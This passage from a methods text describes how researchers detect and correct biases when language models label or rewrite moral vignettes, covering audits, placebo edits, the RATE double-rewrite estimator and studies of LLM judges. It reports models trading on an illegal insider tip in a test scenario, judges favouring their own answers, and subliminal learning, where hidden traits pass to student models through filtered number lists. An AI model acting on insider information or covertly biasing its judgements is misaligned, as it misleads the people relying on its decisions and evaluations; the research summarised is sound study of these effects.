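Researchers often want more than an average or a simple difference. To test whether the motive still matters after allowing for the size of the patient's bill, they might fit a regression, an equation that relates the label to several features at once. Naoki Egami and colleagues introduced *design-based supervised learning* for such analyses in 2023. The method is "design-based" because it relies on the researcher's control over which cases people label, and it needs no assumption about the model's errors.

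The researcher first assigns each case a probability $\pi_i$ of going to a human labeller, which must be above zero for every case. Let $R_i = 1$ if people label the case and 0 if they don't. The researcher then replaces the model's label with

$$H_i^* = L_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(H_i - L_i)$$

and uses $H_i^*$ as the outcome in the regression.

In the earlier example, each case had a 4% chance of getting a human label, so $1/\pi_i = 25$. A case that only the model labelled keeps its label. If the model labels a case "wrong" (1) and people label it "not wrong" (0), the new value is $1 + 25(0 - 1) = -24$. The correction is this large because each human-labelled case stands for 25 cases. The value is not meaningful for a single case, but the mean of $H_i^*$ over all 10,000 cases is again 58%, the right answer. In a regression, the same adjustment corrects the estimated effect of each feature,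 including which version of the story a respondent read.

The probabilities can differ between cases. If a researcher suspects that safety tuning distorts labels mainly in severe cases, people could label 20% of the severe cases and 2% of the mild ones. Each human-labelled severe case would then count five times and each mild one fifty times. The earlier correction for refusals used the same kind of weighting but had to assume that written and refused versions in a group were alike. This correction doesn't need that assumption because the researcher sets the probabilities.

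To collect human labels where they are most useful, Kristina Gligorić and colleagues proposed *confidence-driven inference* in 2024, in which people are more likely to label the cases that the model is least confident about. The weakness for moral labels is that a safety-tuned model may be very confident in the cases where its training has led it to disagree with the respondents. The estimate would still be unbiased, because every case has some chance of selection. But if a confident case has only a 1% chance, each error that people find there counts a hundred times, and the result can vary widely between samples. Sampling by severity or by version is safer unless the researcher has checked that the model's confidence predicts its agreement with people.

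### Whose judgement counts as correct

Both methods treat the human label as the truth, so the corrected figure estimates what the chosen labellers would say about all the cases. Suppose the 60% in the example came from former patients, and a panel of nurses would call only 45% of the same 400 cases wrong. With the same model labels, the corrected figure would be 58% with the patients and 43% with the nurses. Neither figure is more accurate, because each estimates the judgements of a different group.

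Who should provide the human labels depends on what the label is meant to record. If it records whether a respondent blames the nurse, the respondent is the best authority. A survey can ask a random subset of respondents to choose between "I blame her" and "I don't blame her" after they write their explanation, and use their choices as the human labels. If the label is a verdict on the nurse's conduct, the labellers should come from the population the study is about.

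Researchers also have to decide what to do when labellers disagree. If, for each story, 55% of the panel thinks the nurse acted wrongly, a majority vote labels every story "wrong" and the corrected figure is 100%. Using one randomly chosen panel member's answer per story gives about 55%. Majority votes are sensible for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a text mentions the commission, but for moral verdicts they discard the minority view and can turn a slight difference between two versions into a complete reversal.

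The panel members must also choose the labels themselves. People hired online may use language models for labels, as some do for survey answers. If a fifth of the labels in the example had come from the model being corrected, the average difference would shrink from −12 points to −9.6, and the corrected figure would be 60.4% instead of 58%. This estimate would be worse but look more precise, because people and the model would appear to agree more often, which would shrink the standard error.

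### Missing and altered stories

A human panel can only correct the labels of existing texts, so the corrected average still leaves out any stories that the generator refused to write.

Human labels can't correct for a prompt that the generator has softened either. If the generator turned the nurse's lie into "an optimistic account of his cover", the panel may reasonably judge this less wrong than a lie, and the correction will move the model's label towards that judgement. The estimate will be right for a nurse who exaggerated, although the researcher asked about one who lied.

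## Tests for a generator's moral assumptions

To find out whether a generator has softened its stories, a researcher has to test both the generator and the texts it writes. Five tests are useful, but a generator can pass any one of them and still add its own moral judgements.

### Human audit

In an audit, people compare a random sample of perturbations with the originals and decide whether each one follows the instruction, which gives a failure rate. If most failures go in one direction, such as giving wrongdoers excuses, they also reveal a moral assumption.

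An audit that finds no failures does not rule out a low failure rate. If a share $p$ of the texts is faulty, a random sample of 100 contains no faulty text with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so a perfect result is compatible with some 900 faulty texts in a set of 30,000. The same limit applies to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit, in which both reviewers found the core conflict intact in all 100 texts. At the same 5% threshold, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 texts without a failure. As with human labels, the sample should include a larger share of severe cases if softening is most likely in them.

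A larger sample won't help if the shift is too small for any single text to fail. Suppose the generator makes the nurse sound slightly more considerate in every paraphrase. Each paraphrase is acceptable by itself, but together they bias the estimate. To detect this, people rate the conduct in both versions without knowing which is the original, and the researcher averages the differences. If $d$ is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of those differences, an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires

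$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

pairs. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, that is 196 pairs. With 100 pairs, the chance of detection is only about 50%. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point on the seven-point scale, the shift is 0.2 points, which hardly matters next to a 1.8-point effect of the motive but would seriously distort an effect of half a point.

This calculation works for paraphrases because their average shift should be zero, but the commission version should change the ratings by an amount nobody knows in advance. Auditors also miss any assumption they share with the generator.

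### Changes in two directions

For changes that should affect the judgement, the researcher can ask for two versions of each story, one that makes the conduct worse and one that makes it better by the same amount. In the nurse's case, she could hide a bill of 15,000 dollars instead of 10,000, or one of 5,000. Raters who haven't seen the instructions then score how wrong her conduct is. If $w$, $y$ and $b$ are the mean ratings of the worse version, the original and the better version, the asymmetry is

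$$A = (w-y)-(y-b).$$

A negative value means that the generator moved the story further towards better conduct than towards worse, which suggests softening. These figures are invented:

| Writer | Better version | Original | Worse version | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 | −0.5 |
| People | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 | −0.1 |

The test needs human writers for comparison because equal sums of money aren't necessarily equal moral steps, and ratings near the end of a scale have less room to move. The human writers also produced a slight asymmetry, so only −0.4 points of the asymmetry are specific to the generator.

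The generator may make every rewrite a little milder, whichever direction the researcher asks for. That would lower both $w$ and $b$ and also produce a negative asymmetry. Using the generator's own paraphrase of the story as the midpoint, instead of the original, removes the effect of this general mildness and leaves only its tendency to fall short when asked to make conduct worse.

A generator that halves both changes would have no asymmetry, so the researcher should also compare the distance between the two versions, which is 1.7 points for the generator and 2.1 for people. Refusals can also hide a problem, because the asymmetry will look too small if the harshest versions are missing.

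### Several generators

Another test is to give several generators the same stories and instructions and estimate the effect separately from each set of texts. The estimates would differ slightly even if the generators were identical, because each has some sampling error. The researcher therefore takes the variance $s^2$ of the estimates and subtracts the average squared standard error:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \max\left(0,\; s^2 - \overline{\mathrm{SE}^2}\right).$$

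Libert and colleagues use the same subtraction to measure how much paraphrasing alone changes a model's decisions. Without the subtraction, a model that chose each option half the time would look less consistent than one that nearly always made the same choice, because rates near 50% vary more by chance.

Suppose four generators give effects of 1.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.6 points for the nurse's motive, each with a standard error of 0.15. The variance of the four estimates is 0.087. Subtracting the sampling variance of 0.0225 leaves 0.064, so the standard deviation between generators is about 0.25 points. A researcher who used only one generator would report a standard error of 0.15, but including the choice of generator raises it to about 0.29.

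Disagreement between generators shows that at least some of them add something, but not which ones. Agreement proves little if the generators share norms, and models from different developers have edited essays in the same direction. The comparison should therefore include at least one writer whose norms are likely to differ, such as a person.

Combining the generators does not solve this problem. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines questions from several models to build fairer tests of mathematics and language understanding. The models paraphrase each other's questions and correct each other's answers, and the method gives more weight to generators whose results agree with the combined result. The tests' average correlation with high-quality human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. For moral stories, this weighting could do harm. If three generators soften the nurse's lie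 and one states it plainly, the plain one gets the least weight because it disagrees with the majority.

### Placebo edits

An invariance test can also check the generator. The researcher asks it for a *placebo edit*, a change that should make no moral difference, such as moving the nurse's conversation from Monday to Tuesday. The researcher then compares how much the subject's judgements shift after the edit with how much they vary when the subject is asked about the original twice. If the edit has a larger effect, either the subject reacts to the day of the week or the generator changed something else as well.

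Making the same edit with a simple find-and-replace program helps separate the effect of the requested edit from the effect of any other changes the generator makes. If the nurse's rating stays at 3.8 after the program's edit but falls to 3.5 after the generator's, the 0.3-point drop comes from the generator's changes beyond the requested edit.

Editing one kind of surface feature at a time shows which kinds matter. Libert and colleagues did this with a published scenario in which a model trades shares for a company and receives an illegal tip. They varied the names, the formatting, the tool names or the wording, and ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B traded on the tip in anywhere from 0 to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version. These are the effects across the four models that ever did so, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

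| Feature changed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| AI system's, manager's or share's name, or tool names | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Company name or formatting | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Wording and sentence structure | above 0.53 |

The researchers suggest that the effect grows as more of the text changes, but new wording also gives the writer more opportunity to change the substance. If a rewrite attributed the tip to "a contact" instead of "a reliable source", the trade would be less likely to pay off, and a model could sensibly decline it. The paper says that the variants preserve every feature of the decision, but it does not say who or what wrote the variants, and it reports no human check. The effects of changing names are therefore better evidence of arbitrary behaviour than the effect of changing the wording, even though the latter is larger.

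The placebo test also depends on which models are used as subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded on the tip in 27,000 runs of the altered versions, so with subjects like these, a generator would pass the test however badly it had distorted the story.

A well-known prompt is also a poor baseline because models may already be familiar with it, a problem that unpublished stories avoid. *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, a post by the Aithos Foundation, describes 200 variants of the same trading scenario. Llama 3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and in 1% with shorter versions. The researchers suspect that some models react to the published text itself. If so, comparing each variant with the original would wrongly attribute the difference to the variants. But a much shorter version must also omit some details,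 and the post doesn't explain how the researchers checked that the variants were equivalent.

The placebo test's main weakness is that its edits are harmless. A generator may change Monday to Tuesday perfectly and still soften the story when it has to add a commission.

### Direct questions

A researcher can also give the generator a set of stories, each with a proposed change, and ask whether the change leaves the moral question the same. A panel of people from varied backgrounds answers the same questions. The researcher then compares how often the generator and the panel answer yes for each kind of change.

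Suppose the panel accepts a swap from lying to silence in 55% of answers and the generator accepts it in 85%. The generator evidently gives the difference between lying and silence less weight than the panel does, and it might make that swap in a "harmless" rewrite. Disagreement within the panel is also informative. If the nurses on the panel accept the swap in 80% of answers and the patients in 30%, the generator's rate is close to the nurses', and researchers studying patients should be especially careful with the generator.

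Because models can favour "no" or whichever option comes last, the researcher should ask each question in opposite forms and with the options in different orders. Even a generator that answers consistently may not follow those answers when it writes. For example, it might answer that a patient's wealth is morally relevant, then delete that detail as background when it rewrites the story. To find such cases, the researcher has to compare the generator's edits with its answers.

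### Why a generator should not check its own work

Having the generator check its own texts would be cheaper than recruiting people, but if it chose "an optimistic account of his cover" as a fair description of the lie, it will probably also judge the phrase fair when it checks the text. If the generator softens 10% of the stories, a checker that detects 80% of these leaves 2% of the set softened, while one that detects only 20% leaves 8%.

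Studies of models that write and mark their own tests show how such errors can accumulate. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write texts for translation. Each model translated all the texts, and the researchers ranked the three translations from first to third. The table shows how a model's average rank on its own test differed from its rank on the other two models' tests. A negative figure means that it did better on its own:

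| Model | Separate program scores the translations | Test writer scores the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues found that when a model both wrote a test and scored it, it ranked itself first on average, even though it had been told to write varied texts. They used languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models tended to repeat themselves, so the exact figures may not apply to English stories. The finding is still a good reason to use different models for writing and scoring.

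Yuan and colleagues examined why models do better on tests they wrote themselves. In mathematics, seven models scored on average 0.103 higher on their own tests than on human-made ones, on a scale where 1 is the average model's score. The advantage was 0.021 when the models only paraphrased human questions and 0.092 when they only supplied the answer key for human questions, because a model that makes a mistake in the key often makes the same one in its answer. This suggests that most of the risk for moral stories comes from a model repeating its own errors of judgement, and less from its familiarity with its own style.

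Some earlier claims that models favour their own answers were too strong. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses another model's equally wrong answer. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On one reading test, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but chose other models' wrong answers even more often. On open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points.

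This correction affects which remedy will work, though it doesn't make self-checking safe. If the generator favours text that it recognises as its own, another model should be a better checker. If the generator fails to detect that "an optimistic account" understates a lie, another model will help only if it can detect such understatements.

The checker's questions should also be as factual as possible. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) studies judges that score answers against lists of criteria. On a health test, Gemma 4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for their own. The bias was comparatively low for instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify. "Does the nurse tell the patient that his insurance will pay in full?" is therefore a better question for a checker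 than "Is this version faithful?"

Related models aren't fully independent checkers either. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the judges never score their own answers, but they can still favour answers from their own model family. Using three checkers from one developer may therefore be little more informative than using one.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a careful reader can't find every influence that a generator's texts might have on another model. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the standard experiment:

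1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes says cats much more often than before.

Subliminal learning matters only if a model trains on the generator's output. For example, a researcher might use perturbed stories to train a *preference model*, similar to the reward models used in safety tuning. If people or a subject model only read and judge the stories, subliminal learning can't occur, because reading a prompt doesn't change a model's weights.

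Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same pretrained model. They theorize that, from a shared start, training on the teacher's output moves the student in much the same direction as the change that gave the teacher its trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

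Later experiments found that transfer was weak when teacher and student had different base models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% did, and their preference rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% did, with a median rise of 2.5 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. Using a different base model therefore greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

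Stories may carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters by training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, while a Nemotron student did not. But Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose. A preference model trained on moral stories can also learn from what the stories openly say. If wrongdoers in them usually have an excuse, the model can learn that pattern without a hidden signal.

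Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a network instead of all its weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 12.9% with an empty system prompt. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training a whole network, but they used a small one with 160 million parameters.

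Preference labels can also transmit traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote number lists, and a judge model told to love a particular animal only picked which list was better and which was worse. Training the student on these choices increased its preference for that animal, and training it on the reversed choices reduced it, though the effect was weak for pandas. Both models were copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the choices came from the judge's internal probabilities rather than from written verdicts.

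In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found small effects when a student learned only from a judge's scores. They detected transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of model, method and animals, and none when the judge came from the other model family.

It is less clear whether the student would learn the moral view itself or only the concepts involved. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that an experiment in which every teacher loves its animal can't distinguish a transferred preference from a transferred concept. When Kim and Choi told judges to hate an animal instead of loving it, the judges' scoring patterns stayed largely the same. By analogy, a preference model might learn to associate nurses with commissions without adopting a moral view of them.

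A researcher can measure the generator's total influence on a preference model by training two copies, one on the generator's stories and one on stories that people wrote from the same instructions, using human labels for both sets of stories. If the copies score a new set of human-written stories differently, the generator's texts have affected the model, whether through their content or a hidden signal.

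## Rewriting twice to cancel the generator's errors

A researcher who can't stop a generator from making unrequested changes may still be able to cancel their effect. Reber and colleagues' method for this, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has the generator rewrite every text twice. They built it to find out what reward models respond to, but it could equally be used to study another language model or a group of people.

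### Three estimates of one effect

Let $W$ be the target attribute, with $W=1$ if a text has it and $W=0$ if not. For the nurse, $W=1$ could mean that she lies for her commission and $W=0$ that she lies for the patient's health. $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of a story that differ in nothing else, and $R$ is the score. The *average treatment effect* is

$$\tau = E[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))].$$

Nobody can calculate this directly from a collection of texts, because each story in it exists in only one version.

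The naive estimate is the average score of the texts with the attribute minus the average score of those without it. This needs no generator, but if the stories about selfish liars are also badly written, the difference includes the effect of the bad writing.

The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with a rewrite that has the opposite value of $W$. Both texts tell the same story, but the comparison also includes everything else the generator changed.

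For the double-rewrite estimate, the generator also rewrites its own rewrite back to the original value of $W$. The researcher compares the two generated texts and ignores the original's score. If $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$, the estimates for a story that starts with $W=0$ are

$$\text{single: } R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(y)$$

$$\text{double: } R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)).$$

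One of Reber and colleagues' examples is a film review full of typing errors. The target attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. The original starts with a vowel and scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

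The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about 60 dollars.

### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the features of a text into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting never alters, such as the topic, and features $\xi$ that it may alter, such as grammar. They prove that, under two assumptions, the double rewrite gives the right answer on average.

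One is that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite:

$$\mathrm{Re}(Y(W,Z,\xi),\,1-W) \overset{d}{=} Y(1-W,Z,\tilde{\xi}), \qquad \tilde{\xi} \sim P_{\mathrm{Re}}.$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The generator may fix typos in one text and not in another, but it must be equally likely to fix them whether it adds or removes the attribute.

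The other assumption is that the off-target changes add to the score separately from the rest of the text:

$$R(Y(W,Z,\xi)) = R_{W,Z}(W,Z) + R_\xi(\xi).$$

Both generated texts then have the same expected value of $R_\xi(\tilde{\xi})$. Subtracting one score from the other cancels this term and leaves $R_{W,Z}(1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(0,Z)$, the true effect for that story. With a single rewrite, the original's score contains $R_\xi(\xi)$ instead, so the difference still includes the effect of the corrected typos.

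Reber and colleagues say that these conditions are sufficient for the method to work, but don't claim that they always hold. Additivity is a strong assumption for moral judgements, because Kagan's objection to adding up the features of a case applies to it. Suppose the generator has the nurse speak warmly in both versions. The warmth might raise her rating by 0.5 points when she acts for the patient, but lower it by 0.3 points when she acts for money, because it makes her look calculating. The estimated effect would then be wrong by 0.8 points, even though the off-target change is identical in both texts.

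### Tests with typos, length and helpfulness

To test RATE on a case where they knew the answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In another experiment, they measured how much a review's length affects a program that detects positive sentiment. This effect should also be near zero. They changed the mix of reviews in steps, from half of the positive reviews being long to all of them. The naive estimate followed the mix closely. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted slightly downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate did not move. The second rewrite therefore helped much less here than with the typos.

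In tests of several leading reward models on ordinary data, the naive method estimated much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. One of the models was designed to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for long answers. By RATE's estimate, it reduced that preference less than the naive comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Nobody knows the true effects for these models, so the results show that the choice of method matters but not that RATE is right.

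The estimate for helpfulness is especially doubtful. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen texts that GPT-4o rewrote for this attribute, seven of which were originally helpful. In three of the seven, the version that was supposed to be helpful again scored lower than the unhelpful one. One original summarised a conversation about treating anxiety, which GPT-4o reduced to "There are pills and talking" to make it unhelpful. The information was then gone, so the rewrite meant to restore helpfulness contained a question about what help the reader needed with pills. Across the seven texts, the single rewrite gives an average effect of about 0.038 on the reward model's scale, and the double rewrite gives almost exactly zero. Seven texts are far too few to estimate an effect, but they suggest that lost information accounts for some of the gap between RATE and the other methods.

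In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double rewrite to vary the length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness of answers, then asked people to judge 100 of the resulting pairs for each feature. Model judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The generator's errors alone can't explain this gap, because the models and the people read the same texts.

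The errors could still lead researchers to blame the wrong feature. In the paper's sample pair for length, the short answer uses the phrase "strengthens muscles" to describe exercise, and the long one uses "muscular fortification". A judge that prefers the long version may be responding to the technical vocabulary. If the generator adds jargon when it lengthens a text and removes it when it shortens one, rewriting twice doesn't cancel the jargon's effect.

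### Softening in one direction

RATE works well with typos because GPT-4o corrects them whichever way it rewrites, so the corrections cancel out. Moral bias may not cancel, because a generator that plays down a selfish lie may not play down a well-meant one, and models portray selfish characters less faithfully than good ones.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose people rate the acceptability of the nurse's conduct out of 10. The version in which she acts for the patient's health scores 6, and a faithful commission version would score 2, so the true effect is −4. The generator polishes everything it writes, which adds 0.5 to either version. It also softens the commission version, which adds another 1.5. Its commission version therefore scores $2 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4$, and its health version scores 6.5.

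The single rewrite gives $4 - 6 = -2$ and the double rewrite gives $4 - 6.5 = -2.5$. The second rewrite cancels the polish but not the softening.

To find the remaining bias in general, let $r_1$ be the average effect of all off-target changes on the score when the generator writes the commission version, and $r_0$ the average effect when it writes the health version. If the effects are additive, the expected double-rewrite estimate is

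$$[R_{W,Z}(1,Z) + r_1] - [R_{W,Z}(0,Z) + r_0] = \tau + (r_1 - r_0).$$

The bias is $r_1 - r_0$, which here is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ points. It is zero only if the off-target changes have the same average effect in both directions.

Ordinary rewriting can also introduce changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite. In one of Reber and colleagues' samples, GPT-4o rewrote a text about a university degree to give it negative sentiment, and changed a list of what the degree "is able to" do into a list of what it "is unable to" do. This changed the factual claim as well as the tone. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o rewrote the text back to positive sentiment. Both estimates therefore attribute the whole drop of about 0.07 to sentiment, although it may mostly reflect a worse answer.

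### Rewriting back as a check

If a generator changed only the target attribute, rewriting a text and then rewriting it back would restore the original score. Reber and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way. They changed the sentiment of a set of answers, changed it back and compared the distribution of scores with the original. The distributions differed, so the rewrites had changed something else.

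The check can miss softening, however. In the sample about the degree, the final score is almost the same as the original, although the text in between made a different claim. The nurse's story shows why the starting point matters. In this table, people wrote both originals, and the generator behaves as in the illustration:

| Human original | Score | After one rewrite | After rewriting back | Shift from the original |
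|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health version | 6 | 4 | 6.5 | +0.5 |
| Commission version | 2 | 6.5 | 4 | +2.0 |

If a researcher starts with the health version, the score shifts by only half a point, because the final text has been polished but not softened. The shift from starting with the commission version includes both effects. The two shifts differ by 1.5 points, which is the bias in the double-rewrite estimate, and subtracting it from −2.5 gives the true effect of −4. This works only if both sets of human originals are equally rough. If people wrote the commission versions more carelessly, polishing would raise those scores more, and the researcher would mistake some of the effect of polishing for softening.

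In a simpler design, people write the commission versions and the generator writes only the health versions. With the table's figures, a single rewrite then gives $2 - 6.5 = -4.5$. This is much closer to the truth than the double rewrite's result, and the remaining error is the 0.5 points of polish measured in the first row. People have to write the texts that the generator handles worst, but the generator still does half of the writing.

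Testing both directions is useful even without a second rewrite. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to suggest which behaviours a reward model favours. It tests each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, and counts the suggestion as fully confirmed only if the first score rises and the second falls. If rewriting also polishes the answers and so raises every score, this can help a false suggestion pass when the behaviour is added, but makes it more likely to fail when the behaviour is removed.

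In their best result for one reward model, 65% of suggestions passed when the behaviour was added and 59% passed when it was removed, but only 48% passed both tests. About 27% passed only one. Passing both doesn't show that the measured effect is the right size. For example, the softened commission story would pass because it scores well below the health version, even though the measured effect is too small.

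### A target attribute that changes too little

Softening isn't the only reason that an effect can look too small. The generator may describe the lie accurately but write that the nurse told it "because he needed the treatment, and she would also earn a small commission". Nothing else about her conduct has changed, but she now has a mixed motive when the researcher asked for a selfish one. If only a share $k$ of the requested change happens, and its effect is proportional to $k$, the expected double-rewrite estimate becomes

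$$k\tau + (r_1 - r_0).$$

A complete change of motive with 1.5 points of softening gives a score of $-4 + 1.5 = -2.5$. A 62.5% complete change with no softening gives the same score, $0.625 \times (-4) = -2.5$. The score can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the texts and check the nurse's motive separately from what she tells the patient. The distinction also depends on the instruction. If the researcher asks for "a more harmful version", harm is itself the target attribute, so a version that is too mild has changed the target too little.

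In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured the two kinds of error separately. They scored texts from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, and asked models to change some of these and leave the others alone. *Miscalibration* is the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change. The side-effect score is the movement in other directions divided by the total movement. If a model is asked to raise only difficulty, by 0.4, but raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4, its miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The total movement is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2} = 0.5$, so its side-effect score is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$.

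Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved, and even the best Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718. That model also tended to make texts more formal when asked only to make them harder to read. The double rewrite would cancel this added formality only if the model added just as much when making texts easier.

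Telling a model to change nothing else can weaken the change it was asked to make. When Chang and colleagues left that instruction out and added specific advice on how to make the change, miscalibration for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.667 to 0.444. RATE's prompts include such an instruction, so researchers who use them should check that the target attribute has changed enough. None of these measurements covers moral content, which is harder to score by fixed rules.

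### Measuring how much the text changed

Researchers can correct for an incomplete change by measuring its size and scaling the effect in proportion. Suppose a language model is the subject, and people rate the severity of the nurse's conduct in every text without seeing the instructions. They give the health version 3 out of 10, a faithful commission version 7 and the generator's softened version 5.5. In the double rewrite, the subject's score fell by 2.5 points while severity rose by 2.5. At one point of score per point of severity, the full four-point change would have an effect of −4.

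This assumes that each additional point of severity has the same effect, even at levels the generator never reached. Errors in the ratings usually make the estimated effect per point too small, so several people should rate each text. The calculation also estimates the effect of severity rather than of the motive. It is least useful when the subjects are people, because rating severity and rating acceptability are nearly the same judgement, so the study would be using people's moral views to explain those same views.

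Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, also measure the strength of a feature in the finished text instead of relying on the setting they chose. They strengthen the feature inside a language model as it writes. Comparing average scores would be enough if texts with a strong feature and texts with a weak one did not differ systematically in any other way, but Feldman and colleagues say this assumption "may be unrealistic".

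They therefore adjust for the rest of the text and prove a limit on the remaining error:

$$|\text{bias}| \le 2L\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is how much the two groups' off-target features still differ after the adjustment, and $L$ is the most the score can change per unit of that difference. In the nurse's case, if one unit of softening adds one point to the score ($L=1$) and the groups differ by 1.5 units, the bias can't exceed 3 points. The actual bias in the illustration is 1.5 points. A researcher needs some independent knowledge of both $\delta$ and $L$ to use this limit.

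The adjustment is difficult because a full numerical description of a text also includes whether it has the target attribute, so the other group has no comparable texts. Feldman and colleagues remove the part of the description that the attribute predicts and adjust for the rest. In simulations with a true effect of 5, this gave much less error than adjusting for the full description.

But if the generator softens every commission version and no health version, the attribute predicts the softening perfectly. Removing everything the attribute predicts would also remove the information needed to correct for the softening. The simulations don't test this case, because the researchers generated the outcomes from the descriptions that remained after the removal.

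### Choosing texts that match

A researcher can also deal with softening before anyone rates the texts. In *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, Ben-Michael and Branson (2026) have a model generate many candidate texts with and without the attribute, then choose how often to use each so that the two groups are alike in other respects. They extend the method to texts that a model has edited to add or remove an attribute. The method works on finished texts, so it doesn't require access to the generator's internals. Imai and Nakamura's approach, one of several that *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reviews, instead adjusts for the generator's internal representation of each text, which companies selling access to closed models rarely provide.

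For the nurse, the generator could write ten commission versions of each story. Suppose 40% of them state the lie plainly and 60% soften it by 2.5 points, so the average softening is still 1.5 points. If the researcher uses only the plain versions, the commission version scores 2.5 and the double rewrite gives $2.5 - 6.5 = -4$. Choosing a plain version of every story also avoids losing the most severe cases.

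The method depends on how the researcher describes the texts. The description must be detailed enough to show that "an optimistic account" is milder than a lie, or softened versions will seem to match plain ones. But if it is so detailed that no commission version resembles any health version, nothing will match. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) calls these two requirements *fidelity* and *overlap*, and provides measures of how far an estimate could be wrong because the description omits something. For moral stories, a short list of questions that people can answer, such as whether the nurse states a falsehood and whether she has an excuse, may be more useful than a general-purpose numerical description.

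Selection also fails if the generator softens every version it writes, because there is no plain one to choose.

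## Choosing and constraining the generator

If a generator softens every version it writes, the researcher can give it fewer decisions to make or use a different writer. Either way, someone still has to judge what matters morally in each story, and these controls mostly determine who does.

### A written specification

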